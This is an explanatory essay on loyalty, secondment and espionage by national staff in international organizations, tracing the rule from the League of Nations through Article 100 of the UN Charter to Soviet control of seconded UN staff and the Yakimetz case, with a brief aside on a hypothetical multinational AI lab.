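# Loyalty and espionage among national staff in international organizations

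## International staff, secondment and spying for the home state: the basic terms

An international organization is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, to do something together, such as keeping peace or inspecting nuclear plants. Its member states govern it through councils and assemblies, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work. The organization employs these staff as international civil servants, and in their official work they owe their duties to it and not to any government. But they remain nationals of their own states. Many worked for a government before they joined, and a good number expect to do so again.

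A government that wants to learn what an organization is doing, or to influence it, can therefore ask people who work there. The home state (the state of which a staff member is a national, or which lent that person) may want only an informal account of the mood among staff, or it may want documents or an inspection that finds nothing. The host state, on whose territory the organization works, controls the police and the courts, but the secrets at stake are often not its own.

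The problem would be worse at a multinational AI lab, a proposed kind of AI developer that several states would jointly own, govern and staff. Its most valuable secret would be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The governments with the strongest reason to want a private copy would be the lab's owners, which would also supply its staff.

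### What staff promise

Organizations start by asking new staff to take an oath. The United Nations' *Staff Regulations and Staff Rules, including provisional Staff Rules* (2023) require every staff member to make a written declaration of office, witnessed by the Secretary-General or a representative. The new official promises to work "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to be guided only by the UN's interests, and not to ask for or take orders about the job from any government or other outside source. The last promise follows Article 100 of the UN Charter, in which member states also promise not to try to influence the staff.

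The two duties in that declaration that matter most here are independence and discretion. Independence means serving only the organization and taking no orders about the work from outside it. Discretion means not disclosing the organization's unpublished business to outsiders, even after leaving.

Under the United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, an ethics guide for the whole UN system, staff are not "in any sense, representatives of Governments". This "applies equally to those on secondment from Governments" and to people on loan from elsewhere, so they owe the same duty of independence as career staff. Staff also have no authority to act as go-betweens for the organization and their own governments unless the head of the organization asks them to.

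It is not entirely clear how far other organizations share this view. Tavadian, a lawyer who moved from the UN Secretariat to the UN refugee agency and then to NATO, kept finding that one employer tolerated what another prohibited. In *The international civil service* (2024), Tavadian found hardly any element of independence common to all organizations, apart from a multinational staff under a governing body of several states and a ban on instructions from any one of those states. The terms below follow the UN's rules, which are the most explicit.

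### Five kinds of staff

Suppose an international organization wants the expertise of a physicist for three years, and she has a permanent job at a government laboratory. She could work for the organization under any of five arrangements. Her duties would be nearly the same under each, but the financial terms and the effects on her career would differ a great deal.

| Kind of staff | Who pays | Who promotes | Who can end the service |
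|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | The organization | The organization | The organization |
| Fixed-term staff | The organization | The organization | The organization, if only by letting the contract run out |
| Seconded official | The organization | The organization during the loan; the home government afterwards | The organization; the home government can refuse an extension |
| Gratis personnel | The home government | The home government, though the UN appraises the work | Either side, on one month's written notice |
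| Expert on mission | The UN, by a fee for the task, or nobody | Nobody at the UN; any regular employer elsewhere | The body that gave out the task |

As a career official, the physicist would have resigned from her laboratory and taken an open-ended appointment. Her salary, promotions and eventual pension would come from the organization. Her government could influence her only in the ways any country can influence its people, through family, conviction and perhaps money. On a fixed-term contract she would have the same employer, but only until a set date. She would have no right to renewal, so by the third year she would be looking for work, and her old laboratory would be an obvious place to look.

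Secondment is the loan of a government employee to an organization for a fixed period. Under *Secondment from government service*, a page of the United Nations staffing manual, the employee receives a UN appointment and UN pay and comes under UN rules, but keeps the right to return to her government post, along with her advancement and pension rights there. The UN treats a candidate who has worked for a government as seconded unless she can prove that she resigned, that her employer accepted the resignation, and when it took effect. This rule keeps out recruits who appear to be ordinary staff members but are on undisclosed leave from a ministry.

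Gratis personnel work for an organization while their own governments pay them. They were controversial at the UN in the 1990s. In 1998 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, demanded an early end to the practice. The group's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* reports a delegate's complaint that the Secretariat gave "different figures at different times" for how many such people it had. The practice survived in a narrower form. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999), an instruction to its managers, allows the Secretary-General to accept free staff only exceptionally, either for very specialized skills that the UN lacks or for urgent help with a new mandate. These staff normally cannot supervise UN staff, and they must wait six months after leaving before applying for a UN post. The instruction did not cover the staff of UNSCOM, the commission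 that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, who served under separate rules.

The physicist would sign an undertaking to obey the UN and keep its secrets, as other gratis personnel do. The model agreement in the same United Nations instruction also makes her government responsible for ensuring that she complies. If she commits a breach too serious to wait out the month's notice, the Secretary-General reports it to that government and seeks its agreement to end her service at once. This arrangement is sensible for a lazy or dishonest employee but close to useless for one who is spying for her government, except that the Secretary-General can bar her from the building without asking anyone.

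Experts on mission, who include consultants, human rights rapporteurs and many weapons inspectors, do tasks for the UN without being on its staff. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) require them to make almost the same declaration as staff. The regulations also forbid them to accept pay from any government for their official work. This rule seems at odds with the position of gratis personnel, who have the legal status of experts on mission but are paid entirely by a government. Presumably the ban is meant to cover extra payments and not a salary to which the UN has agreed, but the text does not make that exception.

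The labels vary outside the UN. European Union institutions call people "seconded national experts" if their home employers keep paying their salaries. In the terms used here, they are closer to gratis personnel than to seconded officials.

### Three years on loan

Suppose the physicist comes on secondment, the most common way to borrow a government scientist without taking her from her career. Before she starts, the UN asks for her government's consent through the state's permanent mission, in effect its embassy to the UN, which replies with a formal diplomatic note. A ministry that doubts a candidate's usefulness can withhold consent by not sending the note.

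During the first two years her interests lie mostly with the organization. It pays her, her supervisor there judges her work, and a good record might lead to a longer stay. Under the United Nations Standards, staff should not accept supplementary payments from a government that relate to an assignment, whether before, during or after it, and governments should not offer them. But she also keeps her post at the laboratory, with whatever advancement and pension rights go with it, so she has good reason to keep in mind who looks after that post.

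In the third year, her prospects depend more on her government. If she wants to stay, the organization must want to keep her and her government must agree again, because the United Nations manual requires its consent for any extension. If she wants to go home, her next post depends on people at the laboratory and the ministry, who may care little about her appraisals abroad. If her team reached a finding during those months that would embarrass her government, she could work out how to help it without being asked.

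After a seconded official returns to her government, she still owes the organization confidentiality, but it can no longer stop her pay or dismiss her. The people most interested in what she saw are now her superiors, who are entitled to give her orders on all other matters.

These incentives don't show how she actually behaves, and many people in her position presumably do the job honestly. An organization that dislikes the incentives may still have to accept them. Tavadian observes that an organization may be unable to refuse officials supplied by a state on secondment, because it would lose people it cannot do without.

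### What the latest Standards changed

The current Standards took effect on 1 January 2026. The International Civil Service Commission (2025), which oversees conditions of service across the UN system, began the revision in 2022 with a working group that included the organizations and the staff federations, and adopted the new text in 2025. The General Assembly approved it on 30 December 2025, according to *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System* (Garwe, 2026), a message to the member associations of a staff federation. The other organizations in the system adopt the text through their own governing bodies. The Commission had revised the 1954 original twice before, most recently in the edition published in 2013.

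Most of the new material covers subjects unrelated to spying. The International Training Centre of the ILO's *Human Resources questions* (2025), a paper for the centre's board, lists racism, sexual harassment and exploitation, emerging technologies, social media and data protection. A comparison with the International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2013) shows smaller edits that bear on loyalty. The sentence on seconded staff is unchanged, but the rule on outside instructions has changed from staff "should not" seek or accept them to staff "shall neither seek nor receive" them, which is closer to the Charter.

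The 2013 text already included an understanding that government representatives would not intervene in decisions about a staff member's advancement. The United Nations text now adds that this applies whether or not the staff member asked for help, and that it covers recruitment and any attempt to favour a particular candidate. Under the same text, governments are also to refrain from undue influence on officials who are applying to them for jobs. The physicist is in this position in her third year if she holds a fixed-term contract.

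This seems hard to enforce. The Standards take effect through each organization's own rules, which bind staff but not member states. The new wording on careers also appears to concern careers inside the organization. Secondment expressly leaves it to a ministry to decide whether to promote its own returning employee.

### Reporting, instructions, secrets and sabotage

People use "spying" loosely for almost anything an official does for their home government. Four acts need to be distinguished because they breach different duties and only some are crimes.

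Open reporting is the mildest way of passing information to a home state. A staff physicist, for example, might write openly to her old ministry about the organization's work. Member states own the organization and expect to know a good deal about it, and the United Nations Standards do not disturb the established exchange of information between them and the secretariat. She breaches no duty by sending home a published report. If she becomes her ministry's regular channel into the organization without her chief's approval, she is acting as a go-between, which the Standards do not allow, and her independence is in question. If she includes unpublished results without permission, she breaches the duty of discretion, even if she does so openly. None of this is ordinarily a crime, unless the results are protected by law.

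A staff member who takes instructions from her government breaches the duty of independence, even if she passes on no secrets. She does so, for example, if her home ministry asks her to favour one design over another, or to delay a report until after an election, and she agrees. By asking, her government breaks its own undertaking under the Charter. She also commits a breach if she asks the ministry what it would like, since the declaration covers seeking instructions as well as accepting them. She would usually face discipline rather than prosecution, though some host states have laws against acting as an undeclared agent of a foreign government.

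Passing secrets always breaches the duty of discretion. The United Nations regulations for experts on mission bar them from disclosing to governments, among others, anything they learned through their position and "know or ought to have known" is not public. If the home state asked for the material, the physicist has also breached her duty of independence. She has very likely done so even if nobody asked, because she is no longer acting only in the organization's interests. Whether she has committed a crime depends on the law of the place and on what she took. Espionage statutes often protect the secrets of the state that enacted them, and may not cover an organization's files. The home state could perhaps prosecute her, but it has little reason to, since it received the material.

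Sabotage means deliberately harming the organization's work, by corrupting data, disabling equipment or steering an inspection away from the right building. It can breach the duty of independence without breaching the duty of discretion, because nothing need leak. Wrecking equipment or tampering with computers is a crime in almost any host state, and UN staff must obey local law. Their functional immunity protects them from courts only for official acts. It exists for the organization's benefit, and the Secretary-General can lift it. Under the 1999 United Nations instruction on gratis personnel, the lending government must also repay losses that its people cause through wilful misconduct. Sabotage is harder to identify when a physicist breaks nothing but deliberately does her work a little badly, by checking the wrong samples or taking too long. This is rarely a crime that anyone could prove,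 and to colleagues it looks like ordinary poor performance.

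## How the rule of international loyalty was made, from the League of Nations to the UN Charter

The promise that UN staff sign today comes from the League of Nations, the organization that the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, provided for a Secretary-General and any staff he needed, but it had no rule about whom they would serve.

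The earliest plan was to give the League of Nations national staffs. Sir Maurice Hankey, the British cabinet secretary whom the Allied powers had offered the post of Secretary-General, proposed nine national secretaries. Each would have a staff from his own country, and they would take turns as secretary to the League's Council. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, described the plan in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). The plan followed the practice of prewar international bureaux, which borrowed officials from member governments for short periods.

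Under this plan, governments would have known which officials were theirs, and no official would have had to pretend to set aside his nationality. But a French secretary might have opened the file on a dispute and a Japanese secretary might have closed it, and any state involved could have distrusted the papers prepared by the secretary of the government it liked least. Tavadian points out that states wanted international secretariats partly because they did not trust one another, and that a secretariat that favoured some members could deepen this mistrust.

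Sir Eric Drummond, who became Secretary-General instead of Hankey, built a single staff under his own authority. In a 1931 article, quoted in the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Between internationalism and integrity*, Drummond described its members as "solely the servants of the League". He thought their belief in the League, and their ability to put themselves in the other man's position, had won them the confidence of 54 governments. He was also following the practice of the British Foreign Office, where he had worked for 19 years and where permanent officials served whichever party was in power.

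Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League Council, set out the principles for the League's staff in a 1920 report. The Secretary-General would choose the staff with the Council's approval. He was to look for the best men and women available, but from various nations, so that no nation or group of nations had a monopoly. Once appointed, they were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and became, "for the time being", servants of the League alone. The second phrase left room for a later career at home.

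The League then wrote this into its staff regulations, which told officials to act only in the League's interests and forbade them to seek or receive instructions from any government. A committee of the League's Assembly added that staff should collate documents and do the preparatory work for decisions without suggesting what the decisions should be. As Tavadian notes, these duties rested on the staff regulations alone. A government therefore broke no rule by giving orders to one of its nationals in the Secretariat, although the official broke one by obeying.

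### The Italian and German case against a permanent staff

The great powers soon divided the top posts among themselves. Drummond was British and his deputy, Joseph Avenol, was French. Below them were three Under Secretaries-General, one each from Italy, Japan and, after it joined in 1926, Germany. *The German Attempt to Reform the League* (Lee, 1977) describes these three as liaison men between the League and their home governments, while the directors under them did the real administrative work. In 1928 the Norwegian delegate complained that certain states regarded their nationals at the League as representatives of their own interests. The following year the Assembly set up an inquiry, the Committee of Thirteen.

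When the committee discussed its proposals in June 1930, the German member, Count Johann von Bernstorff, and the Italian member, Gallavresi, were in a minority of two on every point. They opposed long contracts for anyone except translators and technicians. They also wanted to abolish the post of deputy and have the Under Secretaries-General share in the political direction of the Secretariat. The majority preferred more Under Secretaries-General and a career service with long contracts.

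In July 1930 the British magazine The Spectator, in *The League Secretariat*, described the minority report as an attempt to destroy the whole principle of an international civil service by sending national delegates to Geneva on secondment. This was a fair description of the likely effect, but the report's argument was quite strong.

Germany had joined the League six years late, when other countries' nationals already held all the important posts. If those officials stayed until they retired, the founders would keep their advantage for a generation. The Italian government further objected that good specialists did not want to spend their lives in an international bureaucracy and did not fear their contracts lapsing, according to a summary by the Manchester Guardian's Geneva correspondent, reprinted in a New Zealand paper, the Taranaki Daily News, as *League of Nations* (1930). In Italy's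 view, a permanent system mainly protected the "mediocre official incapable of elimination". Italy also calculated that British and French nationals held 40 per cent of the higher posts.

Some people who did not want to help Italy shared part of this view. Harold Butler, a British official who became head of the International Labour Organization in 1932, wrote that year that someone who had lived abroad most of his life was of little use to an international staff, because he no longer represented his own country's culture. Butler did not want "a collection of colourless cosmopolitans". But a career service tends to keep its staff abroad for decades.

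The most serious argument was that the Secretariat's work constantly called for political judgement. The minority report made this argument, according to *Italy and the League of Nations* (Tollardo, 2014), a history of the Italians who worked at the League. If so, the British model did not fit, because a British civil servant could stay out of politics when ministers above him took the political decisions. In Geneva the ministers met only a few times a year. Between meetings a Briton and a Frenchman ran the office, and calling them international officials did not make them any less British or French.

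Germany's case was mostly weak. Ernst von Weizsäcker, who ran the League section of the German Foreign Ministry, told his colleagues in February 1930 that Britain and Italy had eleven officials each, that Germany and France had nine each, and that Germany's share was "completely sufficient". Lee checked the League's confidential staff lists and found that Weizsäcker had, if anything, understated Germany's share. The complaint about the top posts was stronger, since only one of the Germans ranked above the ordinary grade. But the proposed remedy would have replaced dominance by two great powers with dominance by five. The smaller states, whose support Berlin had hoped to win, voted with the majority.

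The argument was also somewhat hypocritical. Albert Dufour-Feronce, the German Under Secretary-General, complained in 1928 that it had become popular to appoint people who had their own government's confidence. Almost all the Germans in the Secretariat had it, and all but a few came from the Foreign Ministry or another ministry in Berlin. Short contracts would have kept such people dependent on the ministries to which they expected to return. But none of this answers the point about political judgement, and the Soviet Union made a similar one thirty years later.

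Supporters of a permanent service prevailed in September 1930, when the German foreign minister accepted long contracts and a pension scheme. In exchange, Britain agreed to send the question of the top posts back to the committee. Two years later the Assembly created a second deputy post and ruled that no state could have more than two nationals among the highest officials.

The same inquiry led to a loyalty declaration. An Assembly committee approved a short version in 1930, and from 1932 every new official had to sign a fuller one before taking up a post. It did not apply to existing staff. Alberto Berio, an Italian diplomat who signed it in 1934, later described it as an unnatural effort to create a new mentality, that of a person who forgets his own country. The UN later adopted most of the League's wording for its own declaration of office.

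### Italian officials with two employers

Many of the senior Italians, Germans and Japanese at the League stayed on the staff lists of their home ministries while the League paid them. The Secretary-General had no official knowledge of this. The UN now addresses this practice by requiring recruits to prove that they have left government service.

Fascist Italy went further with a law of June 1927 that required Italians to get their government's permission before they worked for an international organization, and allowed the government to order them to resign. Anyone who refused risked a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of citizenship. Drummond had protested in March, when he heard of the draft. The new Italian Under Secretary-General, Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, replied that it was only meant to stop some officials abroad from forgetting their duties to their country.

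Paulucci had come to Geneva that month from Mussolini's private office. His instructions from Rome were to keep in touch with the government on League business and to draw anti-Fascist officials closer so that he could watch them. He reported to Mussolini that 6 of the 24 Italian officials in the upper two divisions belonged to the Fascist Party when he arrived, and 20 of 43 when he left in 1932. In the most senior group, membership rose from 5 of 10 to 11 of 13.

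These figures come from a man reporting his own success, and party membership is a poor measure of disloyalty to the League. Some officials joined only to protect their careers, while others were more useful to Rome outside the party. Giuseppe Bruccoleri, who worked in the League's Information Section, wrote to Paulucci in 1926 to ask whether he should join. He reminded Paulucci that he had passed confidential information to the government during the Corfu crisis of 1923, when Italy occupied a Greek island and the dispute came before the League. He explained that he had been able to do such things because Drummond and his colleagues trusted him, since he seemed politically neutral. Paulucci's report of 1932 still did not list him as a party member.

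The case of Giuseppe Rocca, a member of the Economic and Financial Section, is the clearest example of what happened to officials who resisted. Rocca considered it his duty to abstain from all politics while he worked for the League. After he visited a former Italian prime minister who opposed Mussolini, Fascist officials, including the Italian who was then Under Secretary-General, pressed him to resign and go home. He resigned in 1927, changed his mind, fled to Canada and asked for his post back. The Secretariat refused to reopen the matter. He then appealed to the League's new staff tribunal, but it had no jurisdiction over decisions from before 1928. Tollardo concludes that senior officials knew about the threats and lacked the legal and political power to confront an important member state.

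Drummond could do more about appointments. In 1931 he told Italy's foreign minister that he would not renew Paulucci's contract, but then agreed to an extension to spare Rome embarrassment. In 1932 he rejected Paulucci's intended successor because the Italian government had announced the appointment before he had agreed to it. Instead he suggested Massimo Pilotti, a jurist and a less fervent Fascist. This was only a partial success, because Pilotti never gave up his post as a judge in Italy and resigned from the League the day after Mussolini announced Italy's withdrawal.

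That announcement came on 11 December 1937, along with an order for all Italians at the League to resign. The Dominion's *Italians at Geneva* (1937), another New Zealand press report, describes a meeting at the Italian Consulate in Geneva to which the remaining officials were summoned. The organizers asked them to resign and told them there would be no pressure, but hinted that those who stayed would have to take the consequences.

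Six of the seven most senior Italians resigned within days. Mussolini had ordered the Italian Foreign Ministry not to create victims, so it found them work at home. The seventh, Pietro Stoppani, who directed the League's work on economic relations, refused to resign. He wrote to Mussolini that his job was purely technical, that he had not lived in Italy for thirty years and that he was used to thinking and acting independently. He was also about fourteen months from a generous pension. Some junior staff refused for simpler reasons. Berthe Albanesi, a typist who had become Italian by marriage, told the authorities that she knew nothing of her husband's country, not even the language.

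On 2 February 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that the Secretariat had employed 31 Italians, 11 Germans and three Japanese in October 1937 (Hansard, 1938). Five of the Italians had since resigned and left, and five more resignations would take effect in six months. On these figures, two thirds of the Italians had not resigned seven weeks after the order. Tollardo judges that most complied and only a few remained, so either more resigned later or Eden's information was incomplete.

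A member of Parliament asked whether Eden would seek the resignation of the Germans and Italians in the Secretariat, since their countries had left the League. Eden replied that this was not a matter for him, and that members of the Secretariat "are not representatives of their Governments". His reply stated Balfour's principle correctly, though it was generous given what the Italian government had been doing for ten years.

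### Article 100 of the UN Charter

When governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to write the UN Charter, they kept the League's rule and moved it into the treaty itself. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed the text that became Article 100, and the conference accepted it unanimously. Hammarskjöld thought the conduct of German and Italian Fascists had shown the need to bind governments as well as officials.

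The article has two paragraphs, each containing two duties. Under paragraph 1, the Secretary-General and the staff may not, in the performance of their duties, seek or receive instructions from any government or from any other authority outside the organization. "Any other authority" is broad enough to include a political party, such as the one Paulucci was recruiting for. Because the rule covers only official duties, it leaves a government free to tax its nationals or call them up for military service, but not to tell them what to put in a report.

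Article 100 also requires staff to refrain from any action that might reflect on their position as international officials responsible only to the organization. This duty applies even without proof that an instruction existed. In 1928, Drummond had warned Paulucci about public meetings with Mussolini that made him look like an ambassador of his own government. Article 100 gives such a warning a basis in the Charter.

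Under paragraph 2, each member state promises to treat the duties of UN officials, from the Secretary-General down, as "exclusively international". The Italian statute of 1927, which allowed the government to punish citizens for staying in an international post, would be hard to reconcile with this. Each state also undertakes not to seek to influence the staff in their work. A government breaks this promise by trying, even if the official refuses and reports the approach.

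Article 100 of the UN Charter sets no penalty for a state that breaks its promise not to try to influence UN staff in their duties, and it names no body to decide whether a state has done so. It also does not mention secrets. A home ministry that asks an official for a confidential file is plainly trying to influence her in her duties, but one that reads a file she brings unasked, and says nothing, may not have broken the article.

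### Why governments did not get a veto over appointments

The Preparatory Commission, which met in London in 1945 to draft the UN's first working rules, had to decide whether the UN should need a government's consent to hire one of its nationals. The delegate who proposed requiring consent argued that the Secretariat needed the confidence of governments, that governments would have more trust in people they had approved, and that these people would still serve the UN alone once appointed.

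The great majority of states refused because they believed that any special right over appointments would give governments an indirect way to put political pressure on the Secretary-General. A government that can reject every candidate but one has in practice made the appointment, and the successful candidate owes the job to that government. The government could also use its veto again whenever the official's contract came up for renewal. Paulucci's recruits, all of them party members, had recently shown how much influence a home state could have even without a formal veto.

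The refusal to give governments a veto over appointments had limits. The UN has no investigators comparable to those of a national government, so it continued to ask governments for information about candidates, and US loyalty investigations of American staff soon strained the rule. Secondment also requires a government's consent, which gives governments a veto over seconded staff. The Preparatory Commission was wary of secondment because it thought that officials "merely detached temporarily from national administrations" and dependent on them for their future could not be expected to put the international interest fully first.

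### Khrushchev, Hammarskjöld and neutral men

The League had tried to keep its staff neutral by keeping them out of political decisions. The UN Charter made this harder by allowing the Security Council and the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General almost any task, and by 1960 they were giving him very political ones. In July of that year, the Security Council authorized him to provide military assistance to the government of the newly independent Congo, in consultation with that government. The government then split into rival authorities, each supported by different member states, so any choice about whom to consult helped one side.

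The Soviet Union accused Hammarskjöld of bias. In September 1960 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that three people should replace the Secretary-General, one each for the Western states, the socialist states and the neutral ones. The American journalist Walter Lippmann later reported Khrushchev as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". This view implied that no international official could be impartial, so it was safer for each bloc to have its own representative at the top.

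The idea resembled the Italian and German plan of 1930, in which the Under Secretaries-General would have shared control with Drummond. The San Francisco conference had also considered and rejected a proposal for member states to elect deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General, because the deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them. As a sponsor of Article 100, the Soviet Union had itself proposed the rule that its leader now said was impossible to follow.

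Hammarskjöld replied at Oxford on 30 May 1961 by separating two meanings of neutrality. He said the Charter ruled out neutrality in the sense of never taking a stand on a political question, because the Secretary-General had to carry out the decisions of the Council and the Assembly even when some members disliked the result. But he held that acting without influence from national interests or ideologies was both possible and compulsory. An official could have sympathies and ideals, but had to watch them closely and keep them from affecting what he did. "Is not every judge professionally under the same obligation?" he asked. At a press conference two weeks later, he accepted that there might be no neutral man, but maintained that there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

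This answers Khrushchev's inference, because the fact that everyone has loyalties does not mean that everyone acts on them at work. Rocca and Stoppani both defied an authoritarian home government while holding League posts, and Stoppani continued to call himself a patriot. Their cases also suggest that much depends on circumstances. Stoppani had seniority and friends in Geneva and was close to receiving a pension, while Rocca lost his post and ended up in exile.

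The comparison with judges is of limited help because people trust judges partly for safeguards that international officials often lack. A judge normally hears both sides, gives reasons in public and can be overruled on appeal. A judge who had worked for a litigant, and hoped to do so again, would have to stand aside. An international official often works in private, gives no reasons, and may be on loan from one of the states in the dispute. As partial substitutes for these safeguards, Hammarskjöld consulted governments through their missions in New York, set up advisory committees of the states most concerned, and reported back to the Council. These measures helped to check the Secretary-General but did little to check a junior official with access to the files.

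His standard for everyone else was largely a matter of conscience. An official has done his duty if he "knows himself to be free from such personal influences" and follows the organization's aims and the law. This is demanding for an honest official, who may misjudge how much his sympathies have influenced a political decision. The standard is easier to apply to secrets, because nobody hands over a document without noticing. But a dishonest official can always claim to meet it, because only he can judge whether he does. Bruccoleri's colleagues would probably have named him as an example of neutral action.

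Khrushchev's alternative, which the UN did not adopt, would not have solved this either. Requiring three chiefs to agree might have protected each bloc from the others' bias, but often by preventing any action. The Secretary-General had been left to make the Congo decisions because the Council could not agree on them. The plan would also have made confidential material less secure, since each bloc would have had a representative at the top of the Secretariat with strong reason to report home.

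In the same lecture, Hammarskjöld looked beyond conscience to staffing policy. He defended permanent careers as the rule, and wanted the UN to keep officials lent by governments away from assignments where their nationality might embarrass them. The Soviet government preferred to lend its nationals for fixed terms, and some other governments were also reluctant to release theirs permanently.

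## How secondment lets a home government keep hold of its nationals

In 1986 every Soviet national in the UN Secretariat was on a fixed-term contract, compared with 18.5 per cent of French nationals, 16.4 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Britons. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987), the American judge cited these figures from a UN report and asked whether a state could require all its nationals to serve on secondment and still respect Article 100. Hammarskjöld had warned in 1961 that short-term officials should not make up more than about a third of the staff.

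The fullest description of the Soviet system is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). American intelligence agencies wrote it during the Cold War, and it reads as a one-sided argument against the Soviets, so its claims about money and control call for some caution. According to the report, 773 Soviet nationals worked across the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself and 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspection body in Vienna.

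### The job at home and the next contract

The Soviet government nominated its citizens for UN jobs instead of having them apply, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved each name. Moscow then managed many of their careers, moving them between international organizations and related posts in Soviet ministries.

Both the UN and the Soviet mission appraised the work of Soviet staff. The mission's report had sections by a division chief, the local party secretary and a security officer from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Each employee also wrote an annual report estimating how valuable his UN post was to the Soviet operation. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, staff had to report every contact with a foreigner, including meetings for work. Some avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops because they did not want to fill in the report.

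Under these conditions, a good appraisal from a UN supervisor mattered little unless the mission agreed with it. The government's power came mostly from the employee's right to return, though that right looks like a protection for the employee. An official who had served the UN well but annoyed his ambassador still had to go back and work for the ambassador's colleagues.

The government also had a hold on the official before the official went home, because renewal required its consent. A government decides whether its national may stay once every five years under a five-year contract, but every year under a series of one-year extensions. It does not have to give a reason or mention any particular work that displeased it.

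### Salaries

The Soviet government also took the salaries. Each employee handed his entire UN pay to a finance clerk at the mission. The clerk gave him back what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank would earn, plus 10 per cent, and a housing allowance if he lived outside the Soviet compound. When he left the UN, the mission took his pension contributions too.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced the Soviet Union's practice of taking part of its nationals' salaries to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates working for international organizations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. By the 1980s the practice brought in an estimated $20 million a year, or about $26,000 for each Soviet employee. Other member states paid 90 per cent of these salaries.

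This removed one of the main advantages of secondment over gratis service. The UN formally paid these officials, but in practice they lived on an allowance from their government. An official who wanted to keep his full salary had to defy the mission, which controlled his next job.

Some other governments took smaller amounts. A United Nations record of practice under Article 100 in the later 1980s lists exit taxes, fees for work permits and contributions to emergency relief. The Secretary-General held that such charges undermined the independence of staff and were "designed to invade the salaries of officials".

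A government can also create dependence by paying its nationals extra, because the official knows that the government can stop the payments. The UN's ban on payments from governments also covered honours, except those for war service. In 1987 the UN's legal counsel advised that a staff member could not accept the French Légion d'honneur until he had left the organization, even though France was offering it for his earlier service to the French government. The rule gave the Secretary-General no discretion to approve such an honour, so he did not have to judge which ones were harmless.

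### Rotation and reserved posts

Under rotation, a government regularly brings its nationals home and sends replacements. There are legitimate reasons for this, since ministries get back people with international experience, and a poor country may be unable to spare a specialist for a whole career. But rotation also stops officials from staying long enough to build a career independent of their government, and it lets the government choose their successors.

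Rotation works best for the government when each national who leaves a post is replaced by another. *"Exclusive Preserves" and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat* (Meron 1991) defines an "exclusive preserve" as a post that nationals of one state fill continuously. Several influential states, including the United States, had such posts, but the Soviet Union claimed the widest range. It sent the Secretary-General a very short list of candidates for each one. Soviet nationals had headed the department that served the Security Council since 1946, when, according to the first Secretary-General, the five great powers agreed to this arrangement.

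In 1980 the General Assembly declared that no post should belong to any state. It largely undid this in the same resolution by asking the Secretary-General to keep allowing replacements of the same nationality if a state whose nationals served mainly on fixed-term contracts would otherwise lose representation.

Lichenstein (1986), in *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.N.*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explained how the Soviet Union could argue for a Soviet replacement almost every time one of its nationals left. The UN gave each country a target range for its share of professional posts, based largely on its budget contribution. The Soviet range was 175 to 237 posts, and in June 1985 the Soviet Union held 176. If two Soviet nationals had left and people from other countries had replaced them, the Soviet Union would have fallen below its range.

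Lichenstein thought Moscow kept its numbers low on purpose, and the American intelligence agencies said the same. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also make sense if Moscow had struggled to find enough people it trusted to live in New York. Either way, the low number protected the posts.

An expert group proposed in 1986 that no more than half of any state's nationals at the UN should be on fixed-term contracts. Member states did not reach a consensus on its recommendations for ending reserved posts. In 1988, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government announced that its nationals could take long-term UN contracts. According to Meron, only 5 of the 190 Soviet nationals in posts subject to the national ranges were career staff by mid-1990, and 9 of 194 by the end of the year. The Secretary-General still did not advertise professional posts that the Soviet Union regarded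 as its own. Even after a government changes its policy, seconded staff may be slow to give up their jobs at home, and an organization may be slow to stop treating posts as reserved.

### Family at home

A government can put pressure on any official who has relatives within its reach, whatever the terms of the contract. Secondment increases that pressure because it sets a date for the official's return.

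In October 1989, Rong Qiu, a Chinese staff member at the UN in New York, wrote to the personnel office that he would fear for his own safety and his family's if he went home. He had joined protests against the Chinese government's treatment of that year's student demonstrations in Beijing. He did not need to be threatened to recognize the danger. An organization can offer someone in his position a longer contract or help with a visa, but it cannot protect his parents.

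### The Yakimetz case

In the Levcik case of 1974, the UN Administrative Tribunal, which then heard disputes between the UN and its staff, had already considered how far a home government could decide whether an official stayed. It held that a valid secondment needs the agreement of the organization, the government and the employee, and that the competent authorities must set out its conditions, especially its length, in writing. If they have done so, the Secretary-General must take the government's decision into account, but otherwise he cannot use it to justify his own.

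Nine years later, the case of Vladimir Yakimetz tested this rule. The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987) sets out the facts. Yakimetz was a Soviet official who had worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974. In 1977 the Soviet mission recommended him for a post revising Russian translations, and the UN gave him a five-year contract. The offer described him as on secondment, but the letter of appointment did not mention secondment and listed "None" under "Special Conditions".

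In 1981 he moved to an office that planned UN programmes, where his superiors thought highly of him. When his contract ended in December 1982, the UN extended it for only one year. This time the letter stated that he was on secondment from the Soviet government. He accepted it without comment, which later counted against him.

On 8 February 1983 the head of Yakimetz's office told him that he intended to request another extension for him. At about the same time, the Soviet authorities were planning to replace Yakimetz and had already chosen his successor. They wanted him to train the successor, and someone suggested that he travel to Moscow to do so. The UN refused him leave to go.

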